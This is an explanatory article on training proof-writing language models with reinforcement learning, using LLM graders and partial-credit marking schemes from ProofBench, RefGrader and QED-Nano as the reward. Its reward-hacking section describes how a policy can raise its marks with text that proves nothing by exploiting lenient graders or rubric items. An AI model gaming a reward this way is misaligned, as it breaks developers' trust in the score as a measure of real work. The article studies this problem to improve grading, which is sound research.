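# Partial-credit marking schemes as reinforcement learning rewards for mathematical proofs

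## How proof-writing models are trained and marked

Large language models can learn to write proofs in ordinary mathematical prose through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and becomes more likely to repeat the attempts that earned a high reward. The model being trained is called the policy. A second language model, the grader, reads each proof the policy writes and gives it a mark from 0 to 7, the scale used in mathematical olympiads. This mark becomes the reward. The grader follows a marking scheme, which lists what earns, loses or never earns marks on a specific problem.

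Partial credit gives some marks to an incomplete proof, so the policy can learn from hard problems before it can solve them. But the policy can also earn marks with text that proves nothing, and the grader can mark down a valid proof because it differs from the solution the marking scheme is based on. Few published experiments have trained models on proofs this way, and much of the evidence comes from tests in which graders mark existing proofs or from training on other tasks.

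### Proofs and final answers

Reinforcement learning in mathematics began with problems that end in a number or a formula. A program compares the model's final answer with the known one. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) defines the reward as 1 if the two are equivalent and 0 otherwise. The check takes almost no compute and leaves little room for disagreement.

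*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why having a program check the final answer does not carry over to proofs. First, many proof problems have no final answer. For example, the first problem of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) fixes positive integers k and d and asks for a proof that, for every large enough odd n, all the digits of nᵏ in base 2n are greater than d. Second, a model can reach the right answer with a flawed argument. A 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problem asks for all positive integers a and b such that the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a is the same for all large enough n. A model can guess the answer, a = b = 1, from small cases and receive the full final-answer reward, although the difficulty lies in ruling out every other pair.

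This gap was easy to see in *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), which gave that year's six USAMO problems to eleven reasoning models, four attempts each, and had experienced olympiad contestants mark the results. No model got much above 30% of the marks, and seven stayed below 5%. Only one of the 168 solutions those seven wrote earned the full 7 marks. Some of the faults looked like effects of final-answer training. Developers teach models to put the answer in a box where the checking program can find it, and many of the models boxed something even when the problem had no answer to box. On problem 5, QwQ correctly worked out that all even numbers satisfy the condition, then boxed the single number 2. Models also checked a pattern on small cases and asserted it in general, which can help find an answer but doesn't prove it. Petrov and colleagues attribute some of these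 faults to the training method, but their evidence is indirect because they compared finished models and trained none themselves.

By May 2026 the same research group, in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 98% on that year's USAMO.

Formal languages offer a way around the checking problem. A proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, either passes or fails a mechanical check of every step. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, independent mathematicians ran several Lean checkers in November 2026 on a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had produced with the model Claude, and every step passed. But a Lean check verifies only the code, not the prose that accompanies it. OpenAI released a proof on the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 as a paper with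 a Lean file, and Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found that the two contained different arguments, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably does solve the problem. Ma and colleagues, writing a year earlier, also called automatic translation of prose proofs into formal languages brittle. Rewarding a model for proofs in readable prose therefore still requires a way to judge the prose.

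### A language model as grader

Human experts can judge proofs written in prose, but far too slowly for training. *QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) trains a small proof-writing model on batches of 64 problems with 16 proofs each, so each batch needs 1,024 marks. A language model therefore does the marking. Its prompt contains the problem, the proof, instructions and usually the marking scheme, often with a reference solution, which is a known correct proof. The marker returns a whole number from 0 to 7.

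Early attempts to use models to mark proofs went badly. When Petrov and colleagues gave o3-mini a marking scheme and a verified solution and asked it to mark the USAMO proofs, it gave its own proofs 19.5 marks out of 42, whereas human judges had given them 0.9.

Ma and colleagues then ran a more systematic static test. They collected 435 proofs that three models had written for 145 competition problems, and five people with strong competition backgrounds marked them out of seven. Where two or more experts marked the same proof, they agreed to within one mark 87.5% of the time. Six language models then marked proofs of the same kind, with different information in the prompt. With nothing specific to the problem, OpenAI's o3 differed from the expert mark by 1.68 on average and gave 0.92 marks too many. With the reference solution and the marking scheme, its average error fell to 0.96, it no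 longer gave too many marks on average, and it came within one mark of the experts 76.5% of the time. GPT-4o without any context gave 2.6 marks too many. Most of the improvement came from the marking scheme. For five of the six models, the scheme alone gave a smaller average error than the scheme and the reference solution together, though for GPT-5 the difference was slight.

Stronger models mark better, but some still award more than expert humans do. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Claude Opus 4.6's proofs for the 2026 USAMO received 47.0% of the total marks after human review. Grading the same proofs, GPT-5.4 also gave 47.0%, Claude Opus 4.6 gave 58.9%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 66.1%. The reviewers checked marks that the automatic pipeline had already produced, which may have made the human and machine figures closer.

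All these tests are limited because the models that wrote the proofs had not trained against the graders. During reinforcement learning, the policy changes in response to the grader's marks, so a type of error that is rare in a static test can become common.

### From marks to training

For one problem, call it q, the policy writes a group of G proofs o₁, …, o_G. Sampling involves chance, so the proofs differ. The grader gives them rewards r₁, …, r_G. The advantage of a proof is its reward minus the mean reward of the group:

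$$A_i = r_i - \bar r, \qquad \bar r = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

The training step then adjusts the policy's parameters θ in roughly the direction

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)$$

where π_θ(o_i | q) is the probability that the policy writes proof o_i when given q. A proof with a positive advantage becomes more likely, one with a negative advantage less likely, and the size of the advantage sets the strength of the push. No one has to show the policy a correct proof.

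The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO divides each proof's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For example, four proofs with marks 7, 3, 0 and 0 have a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of about 2.87. GRPO also limits how much a single update changes the policy, and its standard form adds a penalty for drifting away from a reference model.

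| Proof | Mark | Advantage | Advantage ÷ standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | +4.5 | +1.57 |
| B | 3 | +0.5 | +0.17 |
| C | 0 | −2.5 | −0.87 |
| D | 0 | −2.5 | −0.87 |

The update makes A much more likely, B very slightly more likely, and C and D less likely. B's gain depends on the other marks in its group. If the marks were 7, 7, 3 and 0, the mean would be 4.25 and the same 3-mark proof would have an advantage of −1.25. The advantage is entirely a comparison with the other responses, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives as the reason GRPO usually draws many samples per prompt.

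Dividing by the standard deviation can make a partial mark count as much as full marks. Suppose one proof in a group of four earns c marks and the other three earn nothing. The mean is c/4 and the standard deviation is c√3/4, so the successful proof's advantage after division is (3c/4) ÷ (c√3/4) = √3, about 1.73, whatever c is. A fragment that earns 1 mark therefore gets the same advantage as a complete proof that earns 7. Without the division, their advantages would be 0.75 and 5.25. On problems that the policy cannot yet solve, even the smallest partial mark can therefore be reinforced as strongly as a complete proof would be.

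When *DeepSeekMath* uses one reward for a whole response, every token (a word or piece of a word) receives the same advantage. If a proof earns 3 marks for a good lemma and then goes wrong, the update reinforces both the lemma and the mistake. Only comparison across many samples can separate them. *DeepSeekMath* also tried rewarding each step of a solution separately, which requires a judge that can score single steps.

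### What the marks mean to human examiners

Under the IMO's *General Regulations* (2025), each contestant receives a whole-number score out of seven for each problem. A jury of team leaders approves the marking schemes before the contest. Afterwards, the leaders and a separate group of coordinators assess the scripts independently, then meet to agree on the score. The maximum total for the six problems is 42 points. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports that seven of that year's 666 contestants earned full marks, and that Huawei and Xiaohongshu said their AI models had done the same.

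The numbers do not mark even steps of progress. Evan Chen, a former IMO coordinator who runs an olympiad of his own, gives the usual American reading of them. It is unofficial. Chen, in *Contest Rules FAQs*, lists the marks like this:

| Mark | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 7 | Problem solved |
| 6 | Tiny slip that the contestant could repair |
| 5 | Small gap or mistake, away from the centre of the argument |
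| 2 | A lot of genuine progress |
| 1 | Significant, non-trivial progress |
| 0 | Special cases, busy work, a lot of writing |

The marks 3 and 4 are missing because examiners first decide whether the contestant has essentially solved the problem. If so, they start at 7 and deduct marks. If not, they start at 0 and add a few. They give a 3 or 4 mostly in two-part problems and unusual cases.

Partial marks often do not simply add up. *Guidance for problem captains* (Chen, 2025) explains the graders' term "2 + 2 = 7", which describes a two-part problem where either half alone earns 2 points and both halves earn 7. A contestant with several small observations often gets the value of the best one instead of the sum. Chen wants a total score to be about seven times the number of problems solved, "plus or minus some pocket change". He worries that a contestant who solves nothing could collect enough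 partial marks on two problems to overtake someone with a complete solution. The main argument against such stingy marking is that it discourages students with low scores. Chen describes the IMO as more generous than the American contests.

Marking schemes for graders use the seven-point scale but usually add up the points item by item, so proof B's mark of 3, which an American examiner would find odd, is an ordinary reward in training.

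### Reward hacking

Reward hacking happens when training raises a policy's reward without improving the performance the reward is meant to measure. In proof training, the average mark would rise while the share of valid proofs stayed flat or fell.

GRPO has no built-in protection against errors in the reward. *DeepSeekMath* notes that current training algorithms assume the reward signal is fully reliable, and that even PRM800K, a set of mathematical solutions carefully labelled by trained annotators, has about 20% wrong labels.

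Olympiad coaches know this problem from human contests. In *Against exploitable rubrics*, Chen (writing as vEnhance, 2024) calls a rubric exploitable if knowing it encourages a contestant to do anything other than solve as many problems as possible. His example is a rubric item for Problem 2 of the 2018 IMO, which gave 1 point for proving that a certain value cannot be zero. A coach who sees that item will tell students to look for others like it. Chen adds that contestants do not need to see the rubric itself, since a hundred past rubrics by the same author would serve as well.

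A policy can pick up habits that earn marks without seeing the marking scheme or planning to game it, because training updates it according to the marks on thousands of its own proofs. If some habit of writing earns an extra mark more often than not, proofs with that habit tend to have higher advantages than proofs without it, and the habit becomes more common with each update.

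## What a marking scheme contains and how models write one

The best-documented marking schemes for language-model graders belong to ProofBench, Ma and colleagues' set of expert-marked proofs. Each scheme consists of checkpoints, zero-credit items and deductions, a layout Ma and colleagues took from Chen's advice to olympiad graders. They tested the schemes by having models mark finished proofs, but did not train a policy on the marks.

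### The parts of a scheme

A checkpoint is an item that earns a stated whole number of marks, for example 2 marks for proving a particular lemma. If checkpoints are additive, the grader adds their marks together. A scheme can also cap the total for a group of items, for example at 2 marks even if a proof contains all of them. When two items fill the same gap in the argument, only the one worth more marks counts.

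When a problem has several quite different solutions, its scheme contains parallel chains, which are separate lists of checkpoints, one for each approach. The grader totals each chain and keeps the highest total, so an attempt that starts two approaches and finishes neither gets credit only for the better start. A lemma that appears in both chains counts once.

Zero-credit items are observations or claims that earn nothing, even when they are true. Typical examples are restating the problem and conjecturing something from a diagram without proof. The scheme lists them because a lenient grader might otherwise count them as progress.

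Deductions take marks away from a proof with a particular flaw. A flat penalty subtracts 1 or 2 marks. A cap limits the total, so a cap at 5 takes 2 marks from a proof with 7 and nothing from a proof with 4. The grader applies only the deduction that removes the most marks and never lowers the total below 0. Slips in notation or arithmetic lose no marks unless they break the argument.

Ma and colleagues give these rules in words. As a formula, if T_c is the total for chain c, then

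$$S = \max_c T_c, \qquad \text{mark} = \max\Bigl(0,\ \min_j d_j(S)\Bigr)$$

where j runs over the flaws the grader has found, and d_j(S) is S − p for a penalty of p marks or min(S, x) for a cap at x. If there are no flaws, the mark is S. Take a proof that totals 7, with one flaw that costs 1 mark and another that caps the total at 5. It gets 5, not 4.

### The scheme for one USAMO problem

Problem 2 of the 2025 USAMO concerns a polynomial P of degree n with real coefficients, no repeated roots and P(0) ≠ 0. For some k smaller than n, every real polynomial of degree k that divides P has at least one coefficient equal to zero. The contestant has to prove that P has a non-real root.

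The natural route is to assume that all the roots are real and look for a contradiction. The ProofBench scheme splits the reference solution into four additive checkpoints:

1. Reduction, 1 mark. Pick any k + 1 roots of P and keep only the factors that belong to them. Anything that divides this smaller polynomial also divides P, so it is enough to treat the case n = k + 1. A complete proof for k = 1 earns the same mark instead.
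2. Pigeonhole, 2 marks. Write P(x) = (x + r₁)…(x + rₙ), and let Pᵢ be P without the factor x + rᵢ. Each Pᵢ has degree k, so one of its coefficients is zero. The first and last coefficients are not zero, which leaves n − 2 positions for n polynomials. Two of them, say P₁ and P₂, must have a zero in the same position, at xᵐ.
3. Consecutive zeros, 2 marks. Let Q be the product of the factors that P₁ and P₂ share, with coefficients bⱼ. Then P₁ = (x + r₂)Q and P₂ = (x + r₁)Q, so r₂bₘ + bₘ₋₁ = 0 and r₁bₘ + bₘ₋₁ = 0. Since r₁ and r₂ differ, both bₘ and bₘ₋₁ are zero.
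4. Lemma, 2 marks, or 1 for a partial proof. A polynomial with two neighbouring zero coefficients can't have all its roots real and distinct. By Rolle's theorem, every derivative of a polynomial with distinct real roots also has distinct real roots. But after enough derivatives the two zeros become the lowest two coefficients, and the polynomial has a double root at 0. A proof by Descartes' rule of signs earns the same marks.

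The scheme caps the mark at 6 if the proof doesn't justify the reduction, at 5 if the lemma has a flaw, and at 3 if the proof stops after the pigeonhole step. It deducts 1 mark for a minor gap, such as never using the fact that r₁ and r₂ differ. It gives no credit for an unjustified "without loss of generality", theorems that the proof merely states, specific examples, or the remark that no root of P is zero.

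Six possible attempts would come out like this:

| Attempt | Checkpoints | Deduction | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, but never uses r₁ ≠ r₂ | 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7 | −1 | 6 |
| Complete, but gives no reason for the reduction | 0 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | Cap at 6, no effect | 6 |
| Complete apart from a flawed lemma worth 1 mark | 1 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 6 | Cap at 5 | 5 |
| Reduction and pigeonhole only | 1 + 2 = 3 | Cap at 3, no effect | 3 |
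| The case k = 1 only | 1 | None | 1 |
| Names Rolle's theorem, checks one cubic, notes that no root is zero | 0 | None | 0 |

The caps rarely change the total, so in practice the scheme is close to a plain sum. Two of them usually repeat what the sum already gives, and the cap at 5 takes effect only when the grader has awarded a partial mark for the lemma. The checkpoints also don't depend on each other. An attempt with the reduction and a full proof of the lemma would get 3 marks without the steps that connect them, even though the lemma is a general fact about polynomials that has little to do with this problem.

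### How human examiners write schemes

Chen treats a marking scheme as a guide to ordinary papers. Each problem has a captain, who writes the scheme and rules on unusual cases, such as a completely different solution or an outlandish mistake. He advises captains to try the problem first, then read the official solutions and, where possible, some students' attempts. They should list the milestones, the weaker versions that students might reach, the claims students might guess without proof, and the likely errors. Once student papers come in, the captain tests the list on a random sample. Chen suggests setting the point values in discussion with other graders, since the problems in a contest should be graded about equally generously.

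Chen prints abridged schemes from four problems of the US Ersatz Math Olympiad (USEMO), the contest he runs. They combine partial marks in different ways:

| USEMO problem | Marks available to incomplete solutions | How they combine |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, Problem 1 | 5, 4 or 1 | Only the best counts |
| 2019, Problem 2 | 2, 1, 1 or 1 | Only the best counts |
| 2020, Problem 3 | 1, 1 and 2 | They add up to 4, but a complete solution gets 7 |
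| 2021, Problem 2 | 3 or 2, on either of two approaches | Only the best counts |

Even the 2020 scheme, whose items Chen describes as totally additive, isn't a plain sum. A contestant who has earned all the marks for individual items but hasn't finished the proof has 4 marks, and finishing raises the score to 7. The ProofBench scheme for the USAMO problem has no such jump. In a plain sum, a step adds as many marks to a fragment as to a nearly finished proof.

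Human schemes often deliberately deduct more for omitting a step than they award for proving only that step. For example, a scheme may take off 1 mark for forgetting the easy base case of an induction without necessarily giving 1 mark for proving only the base case. Special cases also usually earn nothing at the USEMO unless their ideas lead to the full solution or they cover a good part of the problem. The 2021 scheme, for instance, gives 0 for showing that odd n don't work, whereas the ProofBench scheme gives 1 mark for the case k = 1.

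Less is public about the IMO. Its regulations contain no rule on how the items of a scheme combine. A Chief Coordinator directs the writing of the schemes. If a team leader and the coordinators can't agree on a mark, the problem captain considers the dispute, then the Chief Coordinator, and finally the jury. Chen, who helped mark Problem 5 in 2020, sometimes offered a higher mark than the contestant's own leader, because he had deciphered a passage that matched an item in the scheme. Leaders often work hard to see how an unusual partial solution could be completed. At the USEMO, two or three graders read every paper and must agree on the mark.

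So human examiners have a lot of help that the written scheme doesn't contain, while a grader model usually has only the text. There are also few human schemes to copy, because competitions typically don't publish theirs. For *MathArena* (2025), a project that tests models on recent contests, expert graders had to write their own schemes, intended to resemble the real ones.

### How ProofBench generates its schemes

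ProofBench has 145 problems from 2022 to 2025. The Putnam, an American undergraduate contest, supplied 36, and the IMO and the USAMO supplied 24 each. The rest come from the European Girls' and Asia Pacific olympiads and the American team selection tests. Ma and colleagues regard human-written marking schemes as the gold standard, but they had a model write theirs because that approach scales to more problems.

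The model receives the problem, the official solution and a page of instructions. The main rules are:

- Give at least 4 marks to the main idea and the critical steps, and at most 3 to routine work.
- Treat the official solution as fully correct, without criticising or repairing it.
- Don't split routine algebra into three or more 1-mark items.
- Make sure that no combination of items exceeds 7 and that at least one chain reaches it.
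- If a text contains several proofs, mark the best one. If they contradict each other, apply a deduction such as a cap at 5.

The 4-mark rule limits the marks for routine work, but 3 marks for routine work is still more than Chen's scale gives for a lot of genuine progress.

Two experts chose the model and the prompt by rating sample schemes from 0 to 3, where 2 meant mostly correct with details to improve and 3 meant as good as an expert grader's own. On 18 problems, they preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro's schemes to o3's. They then used 36 problems to compare a prompt containing worked examples from the USEMO with one containing no examples. The prompt without examples did slightly better. One expert rated it better on 13 problems and worse on 10, and the other rated it better on 17 and worse on 8. They rated the rest equal.

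The margin was small, and the choice of prompt may have mattered. The longer prompt included a USEMO example whose partial marks are not additive, and the winning prompt left it out. The experts commented that schemes whose items add up to 7 don't match the available contest schemes.

Ma and colleagues report that both experts gave 35 of the 36 schemes from this round a 2 or 3. But two prompts on 36 problems should have produced 72 schemes, and they don't say which 36 they counted. Experts judged about 85% of the schemes in the final dataset reasonable and of high quality, which leaves roughly 20 of the 145 problems with schemes they judged less favorably.

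The experts complained that several schemes still took marks off for small calculation errors, although the prompt forbade it. Many gave marks for merely stating a lemma, which the experts considered the most serious fault, and partial credit usually followed the official solution's approach.

The five experts who marked the proofs could work around these faults because Ma and colleagues told them to use the scheme as a detailed reference, not a rigid checklist. When two experts differed by more than a mark, they first had to agree whether the proof was incorrect (0), showed partial progress (1–3), was nearly complete (4–6) or was fully correct (7). Marks of 3 and 4 are therefore ordinary in ProofBench, though Chen's examiners mostly avoid them. The experts could also see a model's written judgment while they marked, which may have moved some of their marks closer to the model's.

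### Swapping one scheme for another

Ma and colleagues tested how much o3's marking depends on the particular scheme by having it mark the same proofs with different schemes, keeping the reference solution in the prompt. Its average error rose from 0.964 to 1.156 when Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a new set from the original scheme-writing prompt, and to 1.196 when o3 wrote the schemes from that prompt. The share of proofs on which o3 came within one mark of the experts fell from 76.5% to about 70% in both cases.

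Their results table labels the original schemes "human", which is misleading. According to the paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote them, and Ma and colleagues' conference slides describe them as generated by a language model and then verified by experts. The label makes sense only if it means the schemes that the human graders used.

The experts marked the proofs with the original schemes in front of them, so a grader with the same schemes has an advantage, and the new schemes may be just as sensible despite the higher error. Two schemes written by one model from the same prompt and reference solution can still give the same fragment different marks, enough to raise the average error by about a fifth. Any reasonable scheme should give a complete proof 7, so the disagreement is likely to be about partial marks.

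Training depends mostly on how the proofs of one problem compare with each other, and the new schemes did less badly on this measure. With Gemini's new schemes, o3 ranked each problem's proofs about as well as with the originals, with a rank correlation with the experts of 0.515 against 0.502. With o3's own schemes, the correlation fell to 0.460. These correlations are rough because ProofBench has only three proofs per problem.

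### Schemes built from many reference solutions

A scheme written in advance from the official solution can't foresee every approach. Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), in *RefGrader*, start from a large collection of correct solutions that they gathered from AoPS, an online forum for competition mathematics. Gemini 2.5 Pro then works through five steps:

1. It sorts the reference solutions for a problem into groups of similar ones.
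2. It finds the group closest to the proof under examination.
3. It breaks a reference solution from that group into its main steps, centred on the ideas that are hard to come by.
4. It distributes 7 marks over those steps.
5. It looks for errors in the proof, including contradictions with the reference solution, and awards a mark.

This resembles Chen's advice to write a separate scheme for each type of approach. Mahdavi and colleagues tried two other ways of distributing the marks. One scores each step from 1 to 5 for how hard it is to think of, and gives marks in proportion. The other gives marks for reaching milestones, which are intermediate statements from the reference solution or equivalent ones.

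Mahdavi and colleagues tested the methods on two sets of finished proofs. The first has proofs by various models for the 2025 IMO and USAMO, which human judges had marked for MathArena. The researchers threw out most of the proofs with 0 marks to balance this set. The second has 90 proofs by Gemini 2.5 Pro for problems on the IMO shortlist, the pool from which the jury picks the contest problems. Humans marked these on a scale from 1 to 4, which the researchers converted to 1, 3, 5 and 7. The table gives the average difference between each method's mark and the human mark. Its last row gives the difference for a grader that gives every proof the average mark.

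| Method | 2025 IMO and USAMO proofs | Shortlist proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Problem and proof only | 2.32 | 1.76 |
| With a similar reference solution, no scheme | 2.27 | 1.58 |
| With a scheme from the reference solution | 1.49 | 1.26 |
| Marks in proportion to difficulty | 1.33 | 1.19 |
| Marks for milestones | 1.26 | 1.20 |
| Difficulty and milestones together | 1.50 | 1.36 |
| The average mark for every proof | 1.87 | 1.68 |

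Without a reference solution or a scheme, Gemini did worse on this measure than a grader that ignored the proofs. Its marks still correlated with the human ones, and it could tell complete proofs from incomplete ones quite well, but it handled partial credit badly. It almost never gave a mark below 3, so a worthless proof and a proof with some real progress could get the same mark. Adding a scheme fixed much of this, because graders could then separate proofs with no progress from proofs with some, although their marks for the proofs in between were still imperfect.

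Mahdavi and colleagues attribute this to a difference between the two tasks. To reject a proof, a grader only needs to find a gap in it. To judge how far an incomplete proof has got, it needs to know where that approach leads, even if it can solve the problem another way. Ma and colleagues' results with o3 fit this explanation. On proofs that experts had given 0 to 2 marks, o3 gave 1.7 marks more without a scheme or reference solution than with both. On proofs with 5 to 7 marks, it gave 0.8 fewer. Without them, it was also too generous by 1.4 marks on problems it couldn't solve well itself.

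Errors in these places matter because partial credit is meant for hard problems, and most of the policy's proofs on those problems will be weak.

Averaging several runs of the same grader didn't consistently help, except with the difficulty-based scheme, so the gains don't come simply from more computation. Averaging four different methods reduced the error on the shortlist proofs to 1.11.

Only two of the five steps, the matching and the marking, have to run for each new proof. The grouping, the analysis and the scheme don't depend on the proof being graded, so Gemini can prepare them once and reuse them. Mahdavi and colleagues suggest using such a grader as a reward for reinforcement learning, but they didn't train a model with it.

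## Using the marks as a reward

A marking scheme can list a dozen things to look for, but the policy learns from one number per response, so the marks must be combined into a single reward. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the main ways of combining them by training models on medical and scientific questions. The same formulas can be used for proofs, but the results may differ.

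### Turning criteria into one number

In what Gunjal and colleagues call explicit aggregation, the grader checks each criterion separately. If criterion j has weight w_j, and c_j is 1 when the response meets it and 0 when it doesn't, the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so rewards are comparable between a question with seven criteria and one with twenty. A pass/fail reward is the special case with a single criterion. *RubricArmor* (2026) weights all criteria equally, so the reward is the fraction of criteria the response meets.

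In implicit aggregation, the grader reads the whole rubric and the response, then gives one overall score without using a set formula to combine the criteria. The training code rescales this score to between 0 and 1.

An additive marking scheme fits the explicit formula directly. The checkpoint marks are the weights, which total 7, and the reward is the proof's mark divided by 7. Caps and parallel chains need additions to the formula. *RetroChessBench* (2026), a set of problems about reconstructing and proving the history of a chess position, adds a cap to the weighted sum. Its weights total 100, and a grader gives each part of the proof no credit, half credit or full credit. A wrong ending, a fatal error or an incomplete proof then limits the reward to 0.90. An incomplete proof with 95 points gets 0.90, but one with 60 points keeps its 0.60, so the cap only affects proofs that score above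 90. If the grader is unsure or returns a malformed answer, the response gets no reward and is left out of the training data, rather than getting 0.

Gunjal and colleagues trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B using GRPO, with 16 responses per question and GPT-4o-mini as the grader. For explicit aggregation, they weighted essential criteria at 1.0, important ones at 0.7, optional ones at 0.3 and the avoidance of known pitfalls at 0.9. Implicit aggregation did better overall, and they found fixed weights easier to interpret but hard to tune. A single generic rubric did worse than rubrics written for each question, which is at least mild support for problem-specific marking schemes.

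Proof graders often mix the two methods. The grader for QED-Nano reads the full marking scheme and returns one whole number, as in implicit aggregation. But it is also prompted to list the checkpoints and deductions and explain how they add up, though no separate program does the addition.

### QED-Nano's problems and training run

QED-Nano is the clearest published example of training a model on problem-specific marks for proofs. It has four billion parameters, which is very small for a model that writes olympiad proofs, and Qu and colleagues released its data and code.

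They started with forum problems from AoPS and problems with official solutions from national and international contests. They removed problems with images, trivial problems and purely computational ones. GPT-5-Nano, a small OpenAI model, then flagged faulty problem statements, solutions with large gaps, and solutions that other forum users had disputed. To keep test problems out of the training set, they excluded every 2025 contest and searched for near-copies of the benchmark problems. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each of the roughly 5,000 remaining problems, following ProofBench's method.

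Qu and colleagues next measured how hard each problem was for the starting model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking. It attempted each problem 128 times, and GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, marked the attempts. They dropped problems that the starting model solved at a rate of 0.7 or higher, and those it never solved. GRPO learns only from differences within a group, so if all 16 proofs get 7 marks, or all get 0, every advantage is 0 and the computation is wasted. They tried 4, 8 and 16 proofs per problem and chose 16, because with 16 only 2–3% of problems had no successful proof in the group.

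Graded marks make these empty groups rarer. Suppose that 5% of attempts on some problem are complete proofs and 20% earn at least 1 mark. The chance that 16 attempts contain no complete proof is 0.95¹⁶, or about 44%, so a pass/fail reward would give the policy nothing to learn from in almost half of the groups for this problem. The chance that all 16 get 0 marks is 0.8¹⁶, or about 3%, so with graded marks nearly every group would contain a difference to learn from. How much of this benefit QED-Nano kept depends on what its filter counted as success. If only a complete proof counted, the filter removed the problems on which partial marks would have been the only signal.

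Before reinforcement learning, Qu and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train the model to reproduce proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2, a specialised model with 685 billion parameters. They collected 7,500 of these proofs, including incorrect ones, but training on a smaller set with one correct proof for each of 4,300 problems worked better. They started reinforcement learning from the model trained on the smaller set.

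Fine-tuning also made the model prone to repeating itself until it ran out of room, especially when it was failing to find a proof. It often wrote hundreds of thousands of tokens, although none of the fine-tuning examples was longer than 45,000. Early in reinforcement learning, around 60% of its responses exceeded the length limit.

The reinforcement learning used GRPO without the usual penalty for drifting from a reference model. The final run added Reasoning Cache, in which the policy writes part of an attempt, a second model summarises it, and the policy continues from the summary. Training used three such rounds so that the policy would learn to make progress on a problem for longer than one response allows.

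### Choosing a grader by the error in its advantages

A grader for training has to be fast as well as accurate, and the two ordinary measures of accuracy, average error and average generosity, don't quite measure what training needs. Qu and colleagues compared advantages instead. For each problem i and proof j, they subtracted the problem's mean mark from the proof's mark, did the same with trusted marks, and averaged the absolute differences:

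$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}\left|\,(r_{ij}-\bar r_i) - (r^{*}_{ij}-\bar r^{*}_i)\,\right|$$

Here r is the candidate grader's mark, r* is the trusted mark and N is the number of proofs.

If a grader adds the same amount c to every mark for a problem, the mean also rises by c, and the advantages don't change. Suppose human experts give four proofs 5, 3, 0 and 0 marks. Grader X gives every proof 2 marks too many. Grader Y marks the first three correctly but gives the last one 2 marks too many.

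| | Marks | Advantages | Average error in marks | Average error in advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5, 3, 0, 0 | +3, +1, −2, −2 | | |
| Grader X | 7, 5, 2, 2 | +3, +1, −2, −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Grader Y | 5, 3, 0, 2 | +2.5, +0.5, −2.5, −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Y is four times as accurate as X by the usual measure, but only X would give exactly the same training signal as the experts. Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, so a grader that halved every advantage would be harmless, although this measure would count it as inaccurate.

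The argument only covers a shift that is the same for every proof in the group. An extra mark for tidy headings is not a constant shift, because some proofs in the group have them and others don't. A generous grader's shift also can't be constant at the top of the scale, because a proof that already deserves 7 can't get more than 7. A constant shift doesn't affect the update, but it does inflate the average reward that developers watch during training.

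Qu and colleagues first compared five grading prompts on 438 solutions to 22 problems, which human judges had marked for MathArena. GPT-OSS-20B's error in advantages ranged from 1.57 marks with the worst prompt to 1.21 with the best, a version of ProofBench's prompt that tells the grader to follow the marking scheme strictly. They then compared graders on 60 problems from the training set, with four solutions each. GPT-OSS-20B had an error of 1.19 with medium reasoning effort and 1.17 with high effort, and GPT-OSS-120B had an error of 1.16. They chose GPT-OSS-20B with medium effort because it was the cheapest.

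An error of about 1.2 marks matters much more for partial proofs than for complete ones. In a group with marks of 7, 3, 0 and 0, the complete proof's advantage is +4.5 and the 3-mark proof's is only +0.5. An error of 1.2 won't change the sign of the complete proof's advantage, but it can easily make the update discourage the 3-mark proof instead of reinforcing it. In addition, the trusted marks in the second comparison came from Gemini 3 Pro, not from humans. Qu and colleagues had found Gemini's judgments consistent with those of human experts, but the small differences between the models still measure agreement with Gemini.

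### What the training changed

Qu and colleagues tested the model on three sets of problems, and Gemini 3 Pro marked the proofs. IMO-ProofBench is a set of 60 proof problems from Google DeepMind and is unrelated to ProofBench. IMO-AnswerBench has problems of similar difficulty with final answers that can be checked. The scores are percentages.

| Stage | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
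|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.4 | 19.5 | 55.8 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 39.5 | 33.3 | 57.5 |
| After reinforcement learning | 40.0 | 44.9 | 67.5 |
| With a search over many attempts | 56.9 | 62.6 | 76.5 |

The last row uses the same trained model, but lets it write many solutions and rewrite them based on earlier ones. This uses about 2 million tokens per problem, 22 times as many as a single attempt.

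Reinforcement learning raised the ProofBench score by 11.6 points and the IMO-AnswerBench score by 10, but the IMO-ProofBench score by only 0.5. IMO-ProofBench has 60 problems worth 7 marks each, so half a point is about 2 marks out of 420. The trained model also wrote better proofs than GPT-OSS-20B, the model that had marked its work, which scored 38.4% on ProofBench.

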